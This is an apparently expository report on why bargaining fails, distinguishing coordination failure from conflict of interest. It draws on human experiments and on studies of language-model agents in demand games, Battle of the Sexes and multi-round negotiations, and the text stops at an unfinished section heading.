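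Self-serving beliefs about fairness support both explanations, coordination failure and conflict. In the lawsuit experiment, failures fell from 35% to 4% when students listed the weaknesses in their own case, even though every dollar the plaintiff gained still cost the defendant a dollar. The immediate cause was therefore probably mismatched expectations. But the expectations diverged because the students were on opposite sides. Two readers of the same 27 pages with no stake in the case would have had no reason to err in opposite directions.

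The formal definitions depend less on motive. Suppose A and B care only about their own money and use the rules to choose their demands. Whether or not they believe in their rules, the clash at 75 and 50 gets the same labels as the one at 60 and 60. Hammond and colleagues call both conflict, and DiGiovanni and colleagues call both miscoordination. Motive is also harder to identify in AI agents. A company could train its agent on the egalitarian rule out of conviction or because that rule pays the company more, and the agent would make the same demands either way.

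## Tests for telling the two kinds of failure apart

An experimenter who can't observe two bargainers' motives can still rerun a failed negotiation with one thing changed. If bargainers who had each demanded 60 of 100 units now reach a deal, whatever changed was probably one of the causes of the impasse. Four changes are informative: letting the bargainers talk, making every deal worth the same to them, showing them each other's demands, and showing them the least that each would accept.

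More than one of these changes may prevent the same failure. The clash in the Scheduling Game required both a wrong belief and a preference for one slot, so either correcting the belief or removing the preference would have prevented it. Some test results therefore support both labels.

### Letting the agents talk

Letting the agents talk before they bargain should prevent an impasse caused by coordination failure, since they can pick one of the deals that both prefer to no deal. If the agents are instead fighting over shares, each will use the conversation to press its claim, and the impasse should persist.

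Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, ran this test with people. Before choosing, one player or both could announce what they planned to do. The announcements cost nothing and bound nobody. Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, and Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, give the share of pairs that coordinated:

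| Messages before play | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

Crawford puts the rate without messages at 41%, but that figure also draws on two later studies by the same team.

Nearly all the failures disappeared when one player could send a message, even though the players' interests were just as opposed as without messages. This favours the coordination reading. But the players still had a conflict over which deal to choose, which they almost always resolved in the sender's favour.

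When both players can speak, each can announce its own favourite, and then neither knows who should give way. The economist Joseph Farrell modelled this in 1987. In his model, players believe a pair of announcements only if the two fit together, and otherwise ignore them. Take the concert game with payoffs of 2 and 1. Without talk, players in the mixed equilibrium meet 44% of the time and average 2/3 each. Now add one round of announcements, and let *q* be the probability that a player announces its own favourite. In equilibrium, both announcements are worth the same to the other player:

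(2/3)*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.8.

The announcements are compatible 32% of the time, which raises the overall rate of meeting to 62%. Each further round raises it by less. The players meet at most two thirds of the time however long they talk, and each averages no more than 1, the payoff from accepting the other's favourite. Crawford finds the experimental results very close to Farrell's predictions. An impasse that persists after two-way talk is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness, because each player in the model would give way if sure that the other would insist.

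The content of the message may not matter much. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes a 1993 experiment by Cooper's team in which one player chose first but the other could not see the choice. Pairs coordinated on the first player's favourite outcome 62% of the time, compared with 19% when neither player had a special role. A visible difference between the players' roles was therefore enough to help them coordinate, even though no information passed between them.

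Messages improve coordination much less in Chicken. Agranov reports an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which one-way messages raised coordination only from 48% to 53%, probably because the sender has a motive to bluff. A player in Chicken wants the other to make the modest demand whatever it plans to do itself, so announcing a greedy demand conveys little information. In Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, a player who plans to hear Bach wants the other to know it. If two agents talk and still clash, they may have had good reason not to believe each other.

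A change to eBay's German site provides evidence from a real market. Until 23 May 2016, buyers and sellers there could exchange price offers but no messages. eBay then let desktop users attach up to 250 characters to an offer, while buyers on the mobile app still could not. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compares the two groups across 3.3 million negotiations, 44% of which ended in a sale. The new option raised the success rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Since only about 6% of desktop negotiations included a message, the researchers estimate that messages raised success by nearly 8 points where people used them, cutting breakdowns by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks, apparently because sellers were learning what to write.

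A simple comparison would have given the opposite answer, because people tended to send messages when haggling over expensive goods, where deals fail more often. Negotiations with messages thus succeeded less often than those without. An experimenter therefore has to decide who can talk, rather than just compare bargainers who chose to talk with those who didn't.

The 14% does not estimate how many breakdowns were coordination failures, because Backus and colleagues could not tell which failed negotiations had a surplus to lose, and because messages can convey information about the item, such as a scratch on a camera, as well as help settle a price. Talk can also reduce losses from private information. The researchers cite a 2002 laboratory experiment by Valley and others in which buyers and sellers had hidden values. Without messages, they traded about as Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium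 predicts. With messages, they did better than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows for purely self-interested, rational bargainers. So when talk prevents an impasse, the bargainers may have lacked knowledge of each other's limits rather than a common plan.

### Making every deal worth the same

One test is to pay each agent the same amount whichever deal they reach. If opposed interests caused the impasse, the agents should now agree. If they still fail, the failure is one of pure coordination, because they had no shares to fight over.

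*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports an experiment in which pairs of players tried to choose the same option, X or Y, without communicating. In one version, matching on either option paid both players $5. In the others, matching on one option paid the first player $5 and the second between $5.10 and $10, and matching on the other reversed these payoffs. The last column gives the chance that two randomly paired players would match.

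| Larger payoff | Players choosing X | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal payoffs) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

With equal payoffs, X worked as a focal point. A ten-cent difference destroyed this effect, and players then did worse than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than their partners did, so many pairs failed because each player gave way to the other. When it was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, and pairs typically failed because both players insisted. It therefore helps to record how often pairs fail and whether both players gave way or both insisted, as two agents stuck at 60 and 60 did.

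Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes help players coordinate on the obvious label. Larger prizes improved coordination when payoffs were equal but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

Other cues survive a conflict of interest better. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a grid with a base for each and valuable discs scattered between them. Each player separately claimed discs. If no disc had two claimants, both players kept what they had claimed, and otherwise both got nothing. In some two-disc games, each disc lay closer to one of the bases. In others, the positions favoured neither player. The table gives the average share of the available money that pairs obtained:

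| Values of the two discs | With the closeness cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of players claimed the disc nearer their own base, even when it was the less valuable one. The cue added 16 points in that case, compared with 38 when the discs were worth the same. It added 6 points when they were worth 8 and 3, and its effect when they were worth 10 and 1 was too small to distinguish from chance.

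Opposed interests weakened focal points in both experiments, but faster in one than in the other, probably because the cues were of different kinds. X is only the name of an option, and a player has to work out who gains from it before deciding whether to follow it. Closeness links each disc to a person, so the cue that suggests a deal also suggests who should get what. Isoni and colleagues also framed the task as claiming objects, which resembles bargaining more than choosing a letter does. Since the experiments differ in both respects, they can't show which difference matters more.

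The right-hand column of the table shows that, without a cue, pairs did no better with equal discs than with discs worth 6 and 5. Making every deal equally attractive removes the agents' reason to fight but gives them no way to settle on the same deal, so they may fail to coordinate instead. The test is therefore informative only if the agents have a cue to follow once they no longer care about the split.

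Paying both agents the same also removes the inequality between them along with the conflict of interest. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* separates the two effects with a "pizza night" game. A couple must choose the same one of two pizza restaurants, and the wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband at either. The payoffs are unequal, but neither player prefers one restaurant to the other. People agreed less often in this game than with equal payoffs, but more often than in Battle of the Sexes, even when one player got 17 and the other got 4. So inequality reduces agreement somewhat, and conflict of interest reduces it more. A cleaner test would keep the agents' payoffs unequal while making each agent indifferent between the deals.

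Hiding players' payoffs from each other does not separate the two kinds of failure. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (2019), players who knew only their own payoffs still used them to choose, although this could not help them coordinate, and the spatial cues had little effect.

### Revealing the demands and allowing one revision

After both agents demand 60 and fail to agree, the experimenter can show each agent the other's demand and let it revise once. An agent that only misjudged the other should come down to 40, while one that is holding out should stay at 60.

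The result is hard to interpret if both agents can revise at once. If both correct their mistake, they will each ask for 40 and leave 20 units unclaimed. If both stay at 60, each may be expecting the other to come down, repeating the original misjudgment. The test works better when one agent can revise while the other's demand stays fixed, and is then repeated with the roles swapped. The agent that can revise doesn't have to guess the other's demand, because it is simply choosing between 40 units and none.

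An agent that moves from 60 to 40 was not bound to its demand and finds 40 at least as good as nothing. But its first demand may have been a deliberate gamble rather than an innocent error, since an agent that gambled on getting 60 would also take 40 once the gamble failed. An agent that stays at 60 may be guarding its reputation for later deals, or it may object to the split on principle.

People face the same choice in the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, responders often reject offers below 20%, while offers typically average 40–50%. So a refusal is easier to interpret when the remaining share is large. Someone who turns down 10 units may just dislike the unfairness, but someone who turns down 40 is probably determined to get more.

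In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues let people see and change their claims for 90 seconds. Players rarely left discs unclaimed and tended to divide them as equally as the values allowed. Spatial cues mainly affected who got the larger part when more than one such division was possible. This suggests people can resolve many clashes once they see each other's demands. But revising claims for 90 seconds is also a form of haggling, so the experiment mixes this test with the first one.

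AI agents may also change their demands for no good reason. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer run by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, that offered $480 for a camera, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480. A single revision by such an agent means little. One safeguard is to add control runs in which the other side demands 40, so an agent asking for 60 has no reason to change. If the agent revises its demand about as often in the control runs as in the main ones, its revisions are noise.

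### Revealing both sides' true limits

In the fourth test, the experimenter tells each agent the least that the other would accept. If not knowing these limits caused the impasse, the agents should now reach a deal. If they still fail, private information was not the whole cause, and they may be fighting over the split or failing to settle on one. The test can't separate those two possibilities, but it isolates private information, one of the main explanations on the conflict side.

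The experimenter has to supply the bargainers' true limits, because bargainers misstate them in their own favor when asked. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes an experiment with a bonus that should, in theory, have overcome this habit. Agreements became more frequent, but by much less than the theory predicted. Supplying the true limits is often easier with AI agents than with people, because a principal may have written the limit into the agent's instructions.

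Revealing bargainers' limits probably helps most when the surplus is small. Backus and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Bochet and others in which more information raised agreement rates when the surplus was small but not when it was large. Two bargainers can easily conclude that no deal would suit both if the surplus is small, but they are likely to know already that such a deal exists if it is large.

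Bargaining also fails when little is hidden. The last players in a poker tournament can agree to divide the prize money and avoid the risk of playing on. In *When is Bargaining Successful?*, Goldreich and Pomorski studied these negotiations in high-stakes tournaments, where players have little private information and nothing restricts the terms. Players often failed to complete a deal or even to propose one. Some of these cases may not be impasses in the narrow sense, since a player who is confident of winning may see nothing to gain from a deal.

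New information can also start a dispute, as it could in Roth's lottery experiments when the person with the smaller prize learned of the larger one. If two agents still disagree after learning each other's limits, they may be disagreeing about something neither could have raised without that information.

### Two agents stuck at 60 and 60

In an invented case, agents A and B divide 100 credits for their principals. Each can demand 40 or 60, and they reach a deal only if the demands total exactly 100. In both agents' instructions, the first split listed gives A 60, which could make that split a focal point. Without a deal, A's principal gets 10 credits elsewhere and B's gets 15, and each agent knows only its own principal's figure.

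In the transcript, A asks for 60 and privately notes that B will probably take 40 rather than lose the deal. B also asks for 60 and notes that its principal did more of the work. They reach no deal, and their principals lose a surplus of 75 credits.

The rule that demands must total exactly 100 matters for the second test. If demands only had to total 100 or less and every deal paid both principals the same, each agent could safely ask for 40, and they would reach a deal without having to coordinate.

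AI agents don't always respond in the same way to the same situation, so the experimenter runs each version 100 times. The table gives three sets of made-up results, with the number of runs that end without a deal:

| Version | Coordination failure | Conflict | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One agent announces its demand first | 2 | 37 | 3 |
| Every deal pays each principal 50 | 36 | 1 | 2 |
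| One agent sees the other's demand and can revise | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| Both agents know both fallback figures | 39 | 38 | 38 |

With 100 runs of each version, a difference of less than about 14 from the original 40 could easily be due to chance, so only the large drops are evidence of a real effect.

In the first column, the agents fail because they lack a shared expectation about the split. They fail even when the split makes no difference to their principals, and a single announcement prevents nearly all the failures. In the second column, an agent refuses 40 credits even after it learns that the other has asked for 60, but the refusals stop when every deal pays the same. The agent is holding out for the larger share, perhaps to build a reputation.

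In the third column, either an announcement or equal payoffs can prevent the impasse. The agents clashed because they guessed wrong about each other, and they had to guess because each wanted the larger share, so the failure is both a coordination failure and a conflict. The experiments with people most resemble this column. One-way messages raised coordination in Battle of the Sexes to 95%, and people followed focal points much more readily when payoffs were equal.

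If revealing the fallback figures had also cut the failures in the third column to a few, private information would have been part of the cause. For example, each agent might have asked for 60 to find out whether the other was desperate enough to accept 40.

Rigid instructions can make these tests misleading. If both principals have ordered their agents always to ask for 60, the agents will fail in every version, including the one in which all deals pay the same, and that failure will look like poor coordination. The experimenter should read the agents' instructions before running any of the tests.

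### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Going by the notes alone, A misjudged its opponent and B was fighting for a larger share, but a bargainer's stated reasons may not be what caused its demand.

The reasons bargainers give are part of the bargaining if the other side can read them. Agranov describes a version of Battle of the Sexes in which each player privately knew how much they would gain from each outcome. Players tended to exaggerate these gains, although talking still helped them coordinate. Bargainers also learn which reasons work. In the German eBay data, repeat sellers' messages grew more alike over time, and messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to lead to a sale. A seller who cites costs to justify a price may be telling the truth, or may have found that buyers accept this explanation.

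A private note removes the motive to persuade the other side, but it can still be wrong. The students who judged the motorcycle case seem to have believed their own biased guesses. An AI agent's note is just more text from the model, which might have asked for 60 whatever it wrote there. B's note also fits either reading, because B may have thought that its principal's work entitled it to 60, or that A would recognise the work and ask for 40.

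The experimenter can test an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If A asked for 60 because it expected B to accept 40, telling A that agents like B almost always ask for 60 should lower A's demand. If B asked for 60 because its principal did more of the work, changing the case so that A's principal did more should lower B's demand. An agent that still asks for 60 had some other reason as well.

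## How AI models play one-shot demand games

Experimenters can have language models play the same bargaining game thousands of times and change one thing at a time. In the experiments below, two models choose simultaneously, without exchanging offers. Some experiments repeat the game for several rounds, and in those only the first round is strictly one-shot. When a pair fails to split the surplus, the models may have predicted each other badly, or one or both may have insisted on the larger share. Success is also ambiguous, because a model that always asks for half will do well wherever half is the obvious answer, even if it can't predict its partner.

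### Dividing 100 tokens or a dollar

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models and 38 games, including a Nash demand game over 100 tokens. Like most of the games, this one lasts ten rounds. Each prompt gives the rules and all earlier choices and payoffs, and the model responds with its next demand. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and copies of themselves, five times per pairing. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once each.

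In games between models, average demands clustered between 32 and 51 tokens. Anthropic's models averaged 32 to 41, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. The study measures the average demand and its spread, but the failure rate can't be worked out from these. Two players who each ask for 32 leave 36 tokens unclaimed, and two who each ask for 51 get nothing. Models with a low average can still clash. A model that asks for 60 half the time and 10 otherwise averages 35, but would clash with its copy in a quarter of rounds.

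The averages show that not every model always asks for half. A model that did would average 50, so one that averages 32 must often ask for less. When demands are this low, the players may lose more money by leaving it unclaimed than by reaching an impasse.

The same study's Chicken results also suggest that most of these models are not very insistent. Twenty of the 25 took the aggressive option in fewer than 9% of rounds. If two such models chose independently, both would take it less than 1% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but the more cooperative models did not demand less of the 100 tokens when bargaining.

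In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, play a five-round divide-the-dollar game. They paired the models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with its own copy. Each pair played at least four games, for a total of at least 5,520 rounds. They prompted each model to maximise its own money, give a one-sentence reason and state a demand. After each round, each model saw the other's demand and reason.

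In one sample game, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium opened with a demand of $0.40, explaining that it wanted to lower the risk of a clash. Google's Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, asked for $0.50. In the second round Phi-3 raised its demand to $0.45 and Gemma to $0.75, so both got nothing. Phi-3's new demand would have succeeded if Gemma had asked for $0.50 again, but Gemma's would have failed even if Phi-3 had stayed at $0.40. Gemma asked for the larger share, but a selfish player that expected another $0.40 demand would have asked for $0.60. So this clash looks more like poor prediction, or poor arithmetic, than a calculated gamble.

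Across all pairs, models with more similar internal representations earned more. Potter and colleagues gave both models the same texts and scored the similarity of their internal activity patterns from 0 to 1. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 14–30% higher earnings, depending on the texts. The effect of similarity remained when the researchers controlled for the gap between the two models' demands, which tested whether similar models earn more because they make similar demands.

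That control can't rule out a shared habit of equal splitting, because the gap between two demands is a poor measure of whether they are compatible. Two demands of $0.50 and two of $0.60 both have a gap of zero, but only the first pair succeeds. Demands of $0.60 and $0.40 have a gap of $0.20 and leave nothing unclaimed. Similar models may therefore earn more because both tend to ask for about half. Total earnings don't resolve this either, because they combine losses from clashes with money left unclaimed. A model that ends with $2.00 may have asked for $0.40 five times, or for $0.50 five times with one clash.

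### Disputed disks on the Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues also tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which position on a board suggests who should get what. Two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 board, which also holds several disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

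Players can disagree about a disk by both claiming it or by each assigning it to the other. The game therefore resembles Battle of the Sexes more than the demand game, where players who both make modest demands still get what they asked for. Any assignment both players agree on is an equilibrium, so a board with five disks has 32 equilibria.

The rules strongly reward claiming. Suppose a disk is worth 10 points and the other player will claim it with probability *p*. The average payoffs are

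10(1 − *p*) − 2*p* for claiming it,

−2(1 − *p*) for giving it away.

A selfish player should claim a disk whenever the probability *p* that the other player will claim it too is below 6/7, or about 86%. But if both players claim everything, both lose points on every disk.

The researchers described ten boards in words to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters. The basic prompt gave the rules and asked the models to assign every disk, without saying whose score to maximise. The researchers then matched the models' answers with choices 93 students had made in a 2020 experiment by Dor Mizrahi and colleagues, and ran the ten boards 100 times.

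Their scores make it possible to work out how the pairs failed. Two players who both claimed every disk lost 20.8 points each, so the disks were worth 104 points in all. Each point's worth of agreement adds 1 to the pair's joint score, and each point's worth of disagreement takes away 0.4. Two human players scored 51.5 together, so they must have disagreed about 36% of the value. Against an opponent that claimed everything, human Orange players lost 11.1 points, so they must have claimed 53% of the value themselves. Subtracting what both players assigned to Orange leaves the share that both claimed. The table gives the results with a human as Orange:

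| Blue player | Blue's score | Orange's score | Value they disagreed about | Value both claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 39% | 27% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 30% | 17% |
| Fixed rule: nearer player gets the disk | 31.7 | 33.9 | 26% | 15% |
| Fixed rule: claim everything | 37.5 | −11.1 | 53% | 53% |

The larger model failed less often than the human players, and greed explains only part of its failures. It claimed about half of the total value. It and its partners disagreed in 30% of cases, made up of 17% in which both players claimed the disk and 13% in which each assigned it to the other. Players who were only fighting over shares would not give disks away. The model and its partners mostly wanted compatible amounts but failed to predict which disks the other would claim.

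The smaller model was more insistent, claiming about 63% of the value, and most of its failures were over disks that both players wanted. It earned as much as the larger model, but its human partners earned 13 points less.

A selfish player could have earned much more than either model by claiming everything, because the human players claimed only about half. Yet when prompted to maximise its own payoff, GPT-oss-120B scored slightly lower, falling from 28.5 to 27.3. The model either did not find the selfish strategy or did not follow it. More reasoning did not help either, as was also the case in the pure coordination tasks. The joint score, averaged over the two model sizes, stayed between 53 and 55 at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

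The students had made their choices years earlier, in games against other people, so those choices can't show how people would treat an opponent they knew was an AI model.

### Copies in Battle of the Sexes

Two copies of the same model can reach an equal split in the demand game because they reason alike. This doesn't help them in Battle of the Sexes, where they fail if both insist on their preferred outcome or if both give way.

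*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games of this kind. Two were hosted commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played against copies of itself. Each copy was told this, saw the payoffs, and had instructions to maximise its own reward. It then gave a probability for each option. Each game lasted one round, with no messages or shared memory. Each model played each two-player game 12 to 30 times, with the option labels rotated.

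The score is 0 if a pair does as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, +1 for the best joint outcome and −1 for the worst. A pair can "beat Nash" in this sense and still often fail to coordinate. In one version of Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs are 3 and 2, as in Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle. A pair of copies would score 0 in that game by matching only 48% of the time, as players do in the mixed equilibrium.

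The two hosted models scored above 0 in almost all types of two-player game, and several open-weight models did so in most. But some open-weight models scored far below 0 in Battle of the Sexes. The worst, Google's Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88, which with payoffs of 3 and 2 would mean failing to match about 94% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Even scores this high would mean failing to match 21–28% of the time in Battle of the Sexes with the same payoffs. These conversions are rough, because the scores average over games with two to five options.

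Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the copies fail because they reason identically and have no signal for which one should give way. The same models often did well in games where both players only had to pick the same option, but several did badly in a game where both players gained by choosing different options. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5 in that game, although there was no larger share to compete for. Copies can therefore fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict.

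In Battle of the Sexes, the roles differ because each player has its own favourite, but identical rules such as "choose my favourite" still produce a mismatch. A score of −0.88 could mean that both copies were insisting or that both were giving way. Either is poor play even for a selfish agent, because a copy gains by giving way to a counterpart that nearly always insists, and by insisting against one that nearly always gives way. Gemma 4 e4B would have done much better by tossing a coin.

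Some models had less trouble with Chicken. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76, but most open-weight models scored near 0. Across the two-player games, larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

### Selfish personalities

Researchers can make a model more insistent by changing its instructions without changing the payoffs. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave agents either a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality and had them play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes without exchanging messages. If the agents' choices matched, one received 10 and the other 7. Otherwise, both received nothing. The agents ran on four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B), with prompts in five languages. The researchers ran each combination of settings ten times.

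Instructing models to act selfishly sharply reduced both coordination and earnings. Buscemi and colleagues plot these results without giving failure rates, so we can't say how many more rounds failed. But the options and payoffs were the same for both personalities, so the drop is good evidence that insistence can cause a mismatch. It does not show that models without such instructions fail for this reason.

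Insistence does not explain everything in that experiment. In the first round, paired agents running on every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose different options, and they matched less often than the 48% expected from two players randomising with the equilibrium odds. Coordination improved over later rounds, although the payoffs never changed. By the end, Claude's coordination was close to perfect, GPT-4o's was moderate, and Llama remained mostly uncoordinated. The agents could base their predictions on the history of play, and some did this much better than others.

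### One message before each choice

Messages should help agents that fail only because they predict each other badly. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the same research group let each agent send one message before each choice. The researchers tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick with prompts in English, Arabic and Vietnamese and the same two personalities. The agents played either one round or ten, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times. About 1,400 of the games were Battle of the Sexes, roughly half of them with messages.

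Messages gave no consistent benefit in Battle of the Sexes. Llama 4 earned as much or more with messages in Vietnamese, but it often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic, especially in one-round games. In ten-round games without messages, GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination. With messages, it improved only slightly and ended up less coordinated than without them. The confidence intervals are wide and the results are again plotted without failure rates, so small benefits or harms are hard to tell from noise.

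In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages made Llama 4 more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally did slightly worse with messages in all three languages.

These results don't show that the agents insisted on the larger share, because they may instead not have known which of them should give way. Both agents could speak, and people in Battle of the Sexes also gained little from a single round of two-way messages, although one-way messages almost eliminated their failures. A version in which only one agent can speak would separate the two explanations better. If the silent agent followed the speaker's announcement, the earlier failures would have come from not knowing who should give way. If it still chose its own favourite, insistence would be the more likely cause.

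### Why symmetric games understate the difficulty

When two players divide 100 tokens that are worth the same to both, the utilitarian rule ranks all full divisions equally, and the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules all select 50–50. Models have probably also seen many examples of even splits in training. A model can therefore succeed by asking for 50 without working out what its partner wants or expects. A low failure rate in this game is weak evidence that the model could settle a dispute with no obvious compromise.

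When the tokens are worth more to one player than the other, there is no obvious split. If each of 100 tokens is worth $1 to A and $3 to B, dividing the tokens equally gives each player 50, while dividing the money equally gives A 75 tokens and B 25. Two copies of a model that always followed the same rule would still make demands that add up to exactly 100. Their demands would exceed 100 only if each copy followed the rule that favors its own role.

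Two models from different developers could clash in the same way even if neither favoured its own side, because one might have learned to split the money equally and the other to split the tokens equally. A developer that tested its model only against copies of itself would never see this clash. Stastny and colleagues trained small agents on different fairness rules, and the agents often failed in a similar way.

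Even in pure coordination games, people and language models differ about what stands out. Aharon and colleagues asked models to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People trying to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the researchers pooled answers from GPT-oss-120B with answers from people in Nottingham, the coordination score fell by 0.87, on a scale where random choice scores about 1 and people on their own averaged 2.18.

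Those players had no reason to prefer one year to another. In a bargain, each side may also prefer the cue that gives it more, so a person and a model could disagree about both which split stands out and which one they want. To test this, an experimenter could give the players unequal stakes, pair models from different developers with each other and with people, and then swap the roles. Counting clashes separately from unclaimed tokens would show whether the players asked for too much or too little.

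## How AI agents fail in extended negotiations

In an extended negotiation, agents can make offers, argue and revise their demands before anything is final. An agent that misjudges its opponent in the first round can correct the mistake in the second, so impasses should be rarer than in one-shot games. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts that could always profit both sides. Of 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, only 24 ended without a deal.

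Other experiments report anything from almost no failures to nearly half. These figures are hard to compare, because talks can end without a deal for several reasons:

- No deal would have benefited both sides.
- An agent made an error, or the software misread what it wrote.
- The agents did not know each other's limits.
- At least one agent was holding out for a larger share.

### Talks with nothing to gain

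In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated real impasses from justified refusals in a price negotiation called TERMS-Bench. They tested twelve leading models from the spring of 2026 and the older GPT-4o-mini. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, as buyer or seller, against a program whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. A language model put the program's moves into words but did not influence them.

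In a third of these negotiations, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so no price suited both. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in such cases, and the other made one about once in 600. The table covers five of the models in the remaining two thirds, where a worthwhile deal was possible.

| Model | Worthwhile deals missed | Share of surplus kept when it agreed |
|---|---|---|
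| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7% | 70% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 36% |

If Zhang and colleagues had counted all 1,800 negotiations together, Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared to fail about a third of the time.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a field trial in which agents running on Claude models traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In the run that counted, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic reports sales and prices but does not sort the failed talks by cause. Many items may have gone unsold because no buyer wanted them at a price the owner would accept.

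An agent can also lose a deal to a rival. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which nine kinds of negotiating software competed as shippers, who have goods to move, and as carriers. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then determined which agreed deals went ahead, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier and carriers preferring the shipper who paid most.

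One of the carriers had learned to negotiate by trial and error. It found a partner 62% of the time when there were nine shippers and nine carriers, but only 16% of the time when there were seven shippers. It had trained in isolated negotiations, where no rival could take an agreed deal away, and de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the drop to this. It also seems to have charged too much. Its average margin works out at about $255 for each shipment it won, compared with about $40 for a version that trained against rivals and found a partner 92% of the time.

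This collapse is weak evidence about impasses because the match rate doesn't distinguish talks that ended in deadlock from agreed deals that the matching procedure discarded. When a shipper switches to a cheaper carrier, the first carrier loses a deal, but moving the goods still produces a surplus. With seven shippers and nine carriers, at least two carriers also had to go unmatched.

### Errors that look like impasses

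In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had agents running on a small Llama model divide two goods in free conversation. Their software recorded failures in three of 30 negotiations (10%), compared with 30% in an earlier run with cruder software. When they read the three transcripts, they found that two of the pairs had in fact agreed, but one never used the word "ACCEPT" and the other wrote it on the wrong line. The third negotiation failed because a confused agent accepted its own counter-proposal, not because of a dispute over shares. The true failure rate was therefore about 3%.

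Language models in the freight tournament lost deals for equally mundane reasons. The largest DeepSeek-R1 model found a partner only 2.5% of the time, because it rarely answered within 90 seconds on the researchers' single graphics card. A smaller version once tried to accept an offer three times in a row, but each time it filled in a price field that had to be left blank, so it forfeited the talks.

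Errors can also produce deals that an agent should have refused. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier of models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject such terms. Most of these mistakes came from overestimating revenue. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of loss-making contracts, at 36.2%.

GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the worthwhile deals in TERMS-Bench, possibly because it often failed to distinguish good deals from bad ones. If it had been holding out for better terms, it should have got good terms when it did agree, but it kept less of the surplus than any other model. Slow concessions are also an unlikely explanation, because a simple rule that conceded only 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer missed just 7.8% of the worthwhile deals. In a version of the benchmark with business costs, GPT-4o-mini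 walked away from 66% of negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it made.

### Agreements that fall apart

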